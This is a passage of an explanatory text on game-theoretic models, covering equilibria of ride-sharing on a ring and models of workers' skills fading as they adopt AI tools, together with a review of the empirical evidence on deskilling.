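Suppose that all groups within an arc of width θ always share and all others never do. A group at the edge of the arc must be indifferent, because otherwise the arc would grow or shrink. Seen from the edge, the sharers are at angles from 0 to θ, so the expected detour is the integral of sin(x/2) from 0 to θ, divided by 2π. This equals (1 − cos(θ/2))/π, and setting Δu to zero gives

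1 − cos(θ/2) = π/β

With β = 3, cos(θ/2) is −0.047 and θ is 185.4°, or 51.5% of the circle.

To check every other group, let ψ be the angle between its destination and the middle of the arc. The same integration gives

Δu = 1 − (2β/π)(1 − cos(θ/4)cos(ψ/2)) inside the arc

Δu = 1 − (2β/π)sin(θ/4)sin(ψ/2) outside it

Both expressions fall as ψ increases, and they meet at zero at the edge. The table gives their values for β = 3.

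| Angle from the middle of the arc | Share who request a shared ride | Payoff advantage of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | +0.41 |
| 45° | 100% | +0.31 |
| 90° | 100% | +0.02 |
| 92.7° (the edge) | either | 0 |
| 135° | 0% | −0.28 |
| 180° | 0% | −0.38 |

Sharing has a positive advantage for every group that shares and a negative one for every group that does not, so nobody gains by switching. With 360 separate destinations, an arc of exactly 185 meets this condition with no group indifferent, so it is a strict Nash equilibrium. It is therefore stable by the results that Bauer and colleagues collect.

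The arc also recovers if its width changes. If it becomes too wide, riders at the edge face longer detours and return to single rides. But no position on the circle is favoured, since an arc of the same width would be equally stable anywhere. Its position depends on chance fluctuations at the start. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because riders end up sharing rides only to destinations in the arc even though all destinations are alike.

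The next table compares the arc with the uniform state for several values of β.

| β | Uniform share | Share of the circle in the arc | Growth rate of the one-period wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 98% | 91% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 79% | 69% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 16% | 26% | 0.28 |

Losing symmetry therefore reduces sharing when riders mind detours little and increases it when they mind them a lot. At β = 3, total sharing hardly changes, but riders are better off. Expected detours use up the whole discount in the uniform state, while sharers in the arc keep 27% of it on average because their fellow riders are going in roughly the same direction.

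With β = 3, two arcs on opposite sides of the circle, each covering 26% of it, also leave nobody with a reason to switch, so the Nash test does not explain why there is one arc instead of several. But on a continuous circle, the two-arc state is unstable. If one arc becomes slightly wider and the other slightly narrower, riders at the edges of the wider arc have fewer sharers far away from them, and more groups join it. Riders at the edges of the narrower arc find sharing less attractive, and that arc shrinks further.

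### How distant destinations deter each other

Wolf and colleagues explain the arc by asking what happens to every group's payoff when a few more people share at one destination φ′. They call the answer the response function. With two riders, it follows directly from the formula for Δu:

−(β/2π) sin(x/2)

The effect is negative everywhere except at φ′, where it is zero. It is strongest at the destination opposite φ′. At 90° from φ′ it is 71% as strong, and at 10° it is 9% as strong. The published formula omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text correctly describes a fall in the utility of sharing.

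So more sharing at one destination does not directly encourage sharing anywhere. The extra requests make sharing less attractive on average, so overall adoption falls back towards p*. Once it has, groups within 79° of φ′ have a positive advantage, while groups further away have a negative one. The extra requests deter the nearby groups less than average, and the decline elsewhere spares them some long detours. These groups then share more, which deters the distant ones again.

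The same pattern occurs in other systems where an increase at one point suppresses activity mainly at a distance, which Wolf and colleagues call by its usual name, long-range inhibition. In the six-street city, Storch and colleagues found sharing on alternate streets because the company paired only people going to the same or neighbouring streets. On the ring with two riders, the company pairs any two people who ask to share, so the strongest deterrent comes from the far side and sharing forms a single arc.

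### Sixteen riders

With 16 riders, the company can choose among many possible pairs and picks those that minimise the total distance driven. The share at one destination can affect the partners available at all the others, and an exact calculation has too many cases. Wolf and colleagues instead used 100 million random draws for each arc width to estimate the expected detour at the arc's edge.

Simulations with the same β began from two different levels of sharing. In the first, between 0.1% and 0.2% of each group shared at the start. An arc formed and slowly approached its final width over 2,000 time units. In the second, about 95% of each group shared at the start, and the population soon returned to full sharing. Partial and full sharing are therefore both stable under the same conditions.

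Full sharing is easier to sustain with 16 riders because everyone is likely to have a partner with a nearby destination. Going round the circle, the company can pair the first rider with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, or it can start one place later. The gaps between partners under these two schemes add up to the full circle, so in one scheme they total at most half of it, a length of π. Only one rider in each pair bears the detour, so the average detour per rider is at most π/16, or about 0.2. Full sharing is therefore a Nash equilibrium at least up to β = 5.1, whereas the limit with two riders was 1.57.

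By contrast, a rider whose destination is just outside a narrow arc does better to travel alone, though the rider would gain from sharing if everybody did. Nobody going further out requests a shared ride, so any partner must be going to a destination inside the arc, possibly far into it.

Whether an arc's width is stable depends on how the detour at its edge changes as the arc widens. When a narrow arc widens, the expected detour at its edge grows because partners can be further away, and this limits the arc's growth. Beyond a certain width, further widening shortens the detour because the company can then pair riders from opposite sides of the remaining gap. For values of β at which both outcomes are stable, a second, wider arc also leaves its edge groups indifferent. This arc is unstable and acts as the threshold, like 75% stag hunters in the Stag Hunt. A slightly narrower arc shrinks to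 the stable partial state, while a slightly wider one grows until it covers the circle.

Full sharing is the only outcome when β is below a lower critical value, and it is unstable when β is above an upper one. A company that cuts its discount enough to push β above the upper value therefore loses full sharing, and to regain it must raise the discount until β is below the lower value. With two riders, undoing part of the cut restores some of the lost sharing, because the arc shrinks gradually from the full circle as β rises above 1.57 and widens along the same path when β falls.

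The simulations contain a second, smaller dependence on the past. With 360 destinations and 16 riders, there is a 4% chance that a given rider has exactly the same destination as at least one other. If both request a shared ride, the company can pair them without a detour. A group that already shares therefore has slightly more reason to continue than an identical group outside the arc has to start, so the arc stays a little narrower as β falls than as β rises.

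This also affects the claim that no group can gain by changing its decision alone. The replicator equation shows only whether one rider would gain by switching. If all riders to one destination switched together, they would sometimes be matched with each other, so their detours would be shorter than a lone switcher's. As in the Stag Hunt, a joint switch can benefit riders even when a single switch does not. This difference does not arise with two riders, because a group's own share does not affect its payoffs.

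### From low to high demand

Wolf and colleagues repeated the calculation for other numbers of riders. Both critical values of β rise with demand because detours become shorter, so full sharing remains possible with a smaller discount. But the gap between them also widens, so a service can remain at partial sharing under more conditions even though full sharing would be stable.

The possible loss is largest at intermediate demand. At the lower critical value, where the partial state first appears, the arc is narrowest for an intermediate number of riders. With more riders, the arc covers more of the circle, so a population that fails to reach full sharing still gets closer to it.

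A new service starts with few users, which puts it on the side of the threshold that leads to partial sharing. Wolf and colleagues compare this with products that have network effects, but on their ring the network effect is not always present. With two riders, more sharing only makes detours more likely. With many riders, the same incentives can make sharing more attractive as it spreads, because the company finds better pairs.

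Mounmemi, Bertrand and Canalda (2026), in *Carbon Pricing, Behavioral Nudges, and Network Effects in Carpooling*, assume a network effect. In their model, the chance of finding a match is 1 − e^(−κP), where P is the share of people who take part and κ measures the efficiency of the platform. With κ = 5, the chance is 22% at 5% participation and 92% at 50%. The model can have equilibria with low and high participation. At the low one, there are too few people to match, whereas on the ring the available sharers are going to the wrong places. People receive the carpooling rewards only if they find a match, so the rewards do little when participation is very low. Riders on the ring get the discount whether or not they find a match, and it is most attractive when hardly anybody shares.

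### How far the ring resembles a city

Wolf and colleagues call their setting highly simplified. It has one starting point, equal demand for every destination and riders who all dislike detours equally. Prices and demand stay fixed while people adjust, unlike Uber's discount in New York in 2019. Real companies also combine trips with different origins and pick up passengers on the way. Wolf and colleagues expect a two-dimensional street network to produce more complex patterns, but even on the ring each new payoff estimate requires a large simulation.

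They argue that some changes would make little difference. If the rider who avoids the detour had to compensate the one who bears it, each would be equally likely to pay or to receive, so the expected utility of requesting a shared ride and the replicator equation would stay the same. A cap on detours could attract more requests, but the company would then have to turn down some pairs, so fewer riders would actually share a car.

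The model also omits differences between riders, including their access to public transport, and these omissions matter more. Like Storch and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues accept that such differences probably shape the map of ride sharing in a real city more than riders' effects on each other do. They still think that having two stable states could make widespread adoption harder to reach, and that similar effects may contribute to the low level of sharing in New York.

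The ring provides no direct evidence for that suggestion, since sharing would also be low if most riders disliked it. A better test would be to temporarily offer a much larger discount at a busy starting point such as an airport. As with the subsidy for stag hunters, if sharing stayed higher after the discount returned to normal, that would suggest a second stable state.

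## Using AI at work when unused skills fade

In the ride-sharing models, two riders going to the same place have the same payoffs, whatever they chose in the past. At work, payoffs can depend on a person's past use of AI. Someone who has relied on AI for a year may have lost some of the skill needed to work without it, and would then earn less from doing so than a colleague who kept practising. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a population in which people with such histories copy one another.

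Let p be the share of people who use AI (Lambiotte writes x). Each person has a skill s between 0 and 1, which is the quality of the work they can do without AI. An independent worker, meaning someone who works without AI, earns s. Everyone who uses AI earns the same amount b, whatever their skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI:

ds/dt = λ(1−s) without AI, and ds/dt = −λs with AI

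People reconsider their choice once per unit of time on average. Unused skill fades at rate λ, which has a standard value of 0.2, so an expert who takes up AI has 37% of the original skill left after five time units, or five weeks if people reconsider weekly.

Someone who reconsiders looks at a random peer and, if the peer has made the other choice, copies it with probability 1/2 + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff). If m is the mean skill of independent workers, this probability averages 1/2 + 0.4(b−m) for taking up AI and 1/2 − 0.4(b−m) for giving it up. As in the earlier copying models, dp/dt is p(1−p) times the difference between the two:

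dp/dt = 0.8p(1−p)(b−m)

This is the replicator equation at 0.8 times its usual speed, with b−m as the payoff advantage of AI. The skill of AI users does not appear because it does not affect what they earn. But an AI user who copies a skilled colleague and gives up AI earns according to their own faded skill, not the colleague's, so b−m is not what they would lose by switching.

### Frozen and mixed states

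At p = 0 everyone works alone and skills rise to 1, while at p = 1 everyone uses AI and skills fade to 0. Neither state changes on its own, because nobody has a peer who chooses differently. If a few people do switch, the state lasts only if their choice doesn't spread.

In a mixed state, b must equal m. To see how m depends on p, suppose that payoffs hardly influence copying, so people switch regardless of skill. In a steady state, former AI users then replace independent workers at a rate of p/2, and practice has to make up for the skill lost in this exchange. If a is the mean skill of AI users, this requires

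λ(1−m) = (p/2)(m−a)

For AI users, the skill that newcomers bring must offset the fading, so λa = ((1−p)/2)(m−a). Adding the two equations gives a skill gap of m−a = λ/(λ + 1/2), or 0.29, and then

m = 1 − p/(1+2λ) = 1 − p/1.4

As more people use AI, a larger share of those working without it have only recently given it up and are still relearning their skills. AI's payoff advantage b−m therefore rises with the adoption share p, just as the advantage of hunting stag rises with the share of stag hunters in the Stag Hunt. This makes the mixed state at p = 1.4(1−b) unstable. When b = 0.6, the mixed state is at 56% adoption, or 59% when Lambiotte accounts for the actual influence of payoffs on copying. This argument assumes that skills adjust faster than the adoption share changes, but Lambiotte's numerical solutions of the full model confirm the instability.

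### Why returning is harder than adopting

In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI use spreads from a few users only if b exceeds 1, meaning that using AI has a higher payoff than expert work.

A population that relies on AI returns to independent work only at a much lower b. If one person in it gives up AI, that person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts with no skill and has skill s = 1 − e^(−λt) after t time units. During this time, the holdout sees AI users earning b and may go back to AI, at a rate of 1/2 + 0.4(b − s). AI users copy the holdout at a total rate of 1/2 + 0.4(s − b), and they also start with no skill.

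Independent work spreads if each holdout converts more than one AI user before going back to AI. Since both rates are linear in s, this happens exactly when the holdout's average skill over the time spent without AI is higher than b. The table gives the results of Lambiotte's formula for three values of b.

| Payoff b of using AI | Average time without AI | Average skill during that time | AI users converted |
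|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| 0.32 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.6 |

The threshold for return is 0.32, and the threshold for adoption is 1. Between them, both frozen states are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on its history. Above 1, only full adoption is stable. If skills did not fade, both thresholds would be 1. In simulations with 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 people, the chance that the holdouts brought AI use below one half disappeared between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

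This trap differs from the one in the Stag Hunt, where a single stag hunter never does better than the others. Here the payoff of working alone depends only on one's own skill. At b = 0.6, a person who kept working alone would match an AI user's payoff after 4.6 time units and make up the earlier losses after about 11. Holdouts in the model return to AI after 1.6 units on average because they compare only current payoffs.

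Universal AI use is a strict Nash equilibrium under current payoffs for any positive b, because a person without skill who stops using AI earns nothing at first. But it is unstable when b is below 0.32. The folk theorem does not apply here, as in the vaccination model, because payoffs depend on more than p.

The faster people relearn a skill, the less b must fall before they return to working without AI. If skill returned twice as fast, the threshold for return would rise from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which skill fades does not affect either threshold, because experts have not yet lost any skill and holdouts have none left to lose. Lambiotte concludes that training for people who give up AI should make a return easier, while AI tools that keep users mentally engaged would not change either threshold.

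### Populations that look the same

Suppose b = 0.6, 70% of people use AI and the mean skill is 0.6. AI use can then rise or fall, depending on how skill is divided between AI users and independent workers. If all independent workers and 43% of AI users are experts, and the rest have no skill, AI's advantage is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so AI use starts to fall. If instead half of the independent workers and 64% of AI users are experts, the advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so AI use starts to rise.

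Lambiotte simulated many populations with different distributions of skill and found the line dividing those that gave up AI from those that ended up using nothing else. The two populations fall on opposite sides of this line, so the first returns to independent work and the second ends with everyone using AI.

A unit of skill held by an independent worker counts for about three times as much as one held by an AI user. AI users' skill has no immediate effect on what others copy, but they bring whatever is left of it with them if they return to independent work.

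The outcome also depends on how much skill varies among independent workers. The least skilled are the most likely to take up AI, which raises the mean skill of those who remain independent. In 8,820 simulations that started with 70% AI users, always predicting the more common outcome was right 71% of the time. The best rule based on the population's mean skill was right 86% of the time, and equations that tracked p and the mean skill of each group were right 88% of the time. Adding the spread of skill to the equations raised this to 97%.

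The adoption share therefore does not fully describe this population. In the vaccination model, two more numbers, the susceptible and infected fractions, completed the description. Here the population state consists of p and the entire distribution of skill in both groups, because each person's skill depends on their own past. The equation for p depends on the skill distribution only through m, but the rate at which m changes depends on the spread of skill, which in turn depends on finer details of the distribution.

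### A temporary advantage with lasting effects

A period of low prices or free access can temporarily raise b. To study this, Lambiotte makes 2% of decisions random, which narrows the range of b that gives two stable states from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

In these simulations, b rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returned to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 time units, AI use always fell back. When it lasted 16, AI use stayed high for another 400 time units in 30% of runs, and when it lasted 17 or more, AI use stayed high that long in every run. If people decide weekly, 17 units is about four months. The 400-unit limit is needed because chance would eventually move a finite population out of either state.

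As with a temporary subsidy for stag hunters, the push has to last until the population is in the other basin of attraction, but it also has to last long enough for skills to fade. The table shows the effect of the speed of fading. The first two results come from the model without random choices.

| Rate at which skill fades | Unstable share of AI users at b = 0.6 | Weight of an AI user's skill relative to an independent worker's | Length of increase that locks in half of the runs |
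|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.2 | 13 |

Slower fading thus gives a population more time to reverse course, even though it does not change the two thresholds.

### Crowding and lasting habits

A month before Lambiotte's paper, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) presented a closely related model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. People in the model use the Fermi rule, and AI's payoff falls as more people use it, from b to b − cp in the simplest version. The payoff falls because AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI improved individual short stories but made them more alike.

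Crowding works against the effect of fading skills. Lambiotte also finds that crowding leaves the adoption threshold at 1, since a single AI user crowds nobody, but raises the return threshold by c, because a population that relies on AI gets only b−c from it. With c = 0.3 and the standard rates, the population returns once b falls below 0.62 instead of 0.32. If crowding lifts the return threshold above 1, the two options coexist stably when b is between 1 and that threshold, as in the snowdrift game.

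More varied AI output reduces crowding, which makes AI-assisted work more valuable but also makes widespread use harder to reverse. In one example by Frigerio and colleagues, cutting c from 0.25 to 0.10 lowered the threshold for return from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changed the threshold for adoption.

Whether there are two stable states also depends on how long people stick with a choice. If people switch often relative to how fast skills change, everyone's skill stays close to the average. Frigerio and colleagues first analysed this case by giving independent workers the population's mean skill, and found two stable states for b between 0.33 and 0.92. When skills adapted about as fast as people switched, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. Independent workers then keep much of their skill even when most others rely on AI, so working alone remains attractive. In this example, the two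 stable states disappear altogether when skills adapt about 2.8 times as fast as people switch.

However, lasting habits also divide the population by skill. When 40% of people use AI and the mean skill is 0.6, frequent switching keeps nearly everyone's skill close to 0.6, but if people rarely switch, most have either close to full skill or almost none. A policy that prevents a whole population from becoming dependent on AI may therefore still leave many individuals dependent on it.

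### Evidence that skills fade

Neither model has been fitted to data. Both papers cite *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 1,222 participants recruited online. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

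| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. The second experiment screened people with a test they took before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

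These experiments randomly assigned access to AI, so they are good evidence that access lowered performance immediately afterwards. They do not show that people lost skills they already had. The comparison group had just practised on similar problems, so the AI group may have done worse because it missed that practice. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved, so some of the difference may reflect less willingness to try. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again later.

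*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of such a loss.

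The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But doctors using AI in the same months found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no more than they had previously found without it. A change in the mix of patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

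A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Among inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

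Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may have been temporary. In Lambiotte's model, such quick relearning would bring the threshold for return closer to 1. The trial had no comparison group, though, and many months of general experience could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

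AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that doctors trained with AI later performed better, though the study covered only six doctors.

Lambiotte cites studies of earlier technologies that link habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory, and automated flight planning to a decline in the skills it replaces.

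### Assumptions that create the trap

The evidence is weakest on how far skills fall. Lambiotte assumes that they eventually fade to nothing. If instead pay is proportional to the rate at which doctors find adenomas, and the Polish decline is real and complete, AI users would keep 79% of expert skill. With the standard rates, a holdout would average about 85%, so the population would return once b fell below about 0.85, not 0.32. The loss could be larger after a longer period, or if the doctors had not kept doing almost half of their examinations without AI.

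The model of Frigerio and colleagues includes such a lower limit on skill. In its simplest version, with the parameters that gave two stable states between 0.33 and 0.92, the outcome no longer depends on history if AI users keep at least 73% of full skill.

Another assumption is that AI's payoff does not depend on the user's skill. The colonoscopy trials suggest that it can depend on skill, but their results differ on which doctors benefit. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the detection rate of inexperienced doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% but did not help experienced ones. A Danish trial of the same AI system, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a significant gain among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but not among non-experts.

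If skilled people also get more out of AI, fading skill lowers the payoff of both options, which weakens the trap. Lambiotte tested this in a version with mild crowding and 2% random choices, where two stable states exist over a range of b 0.24 wide. The range narrowed to 0.14 when AI users also earned 0.2 times their own skill, and to 0.05 when they earned 0.4 times their skill.
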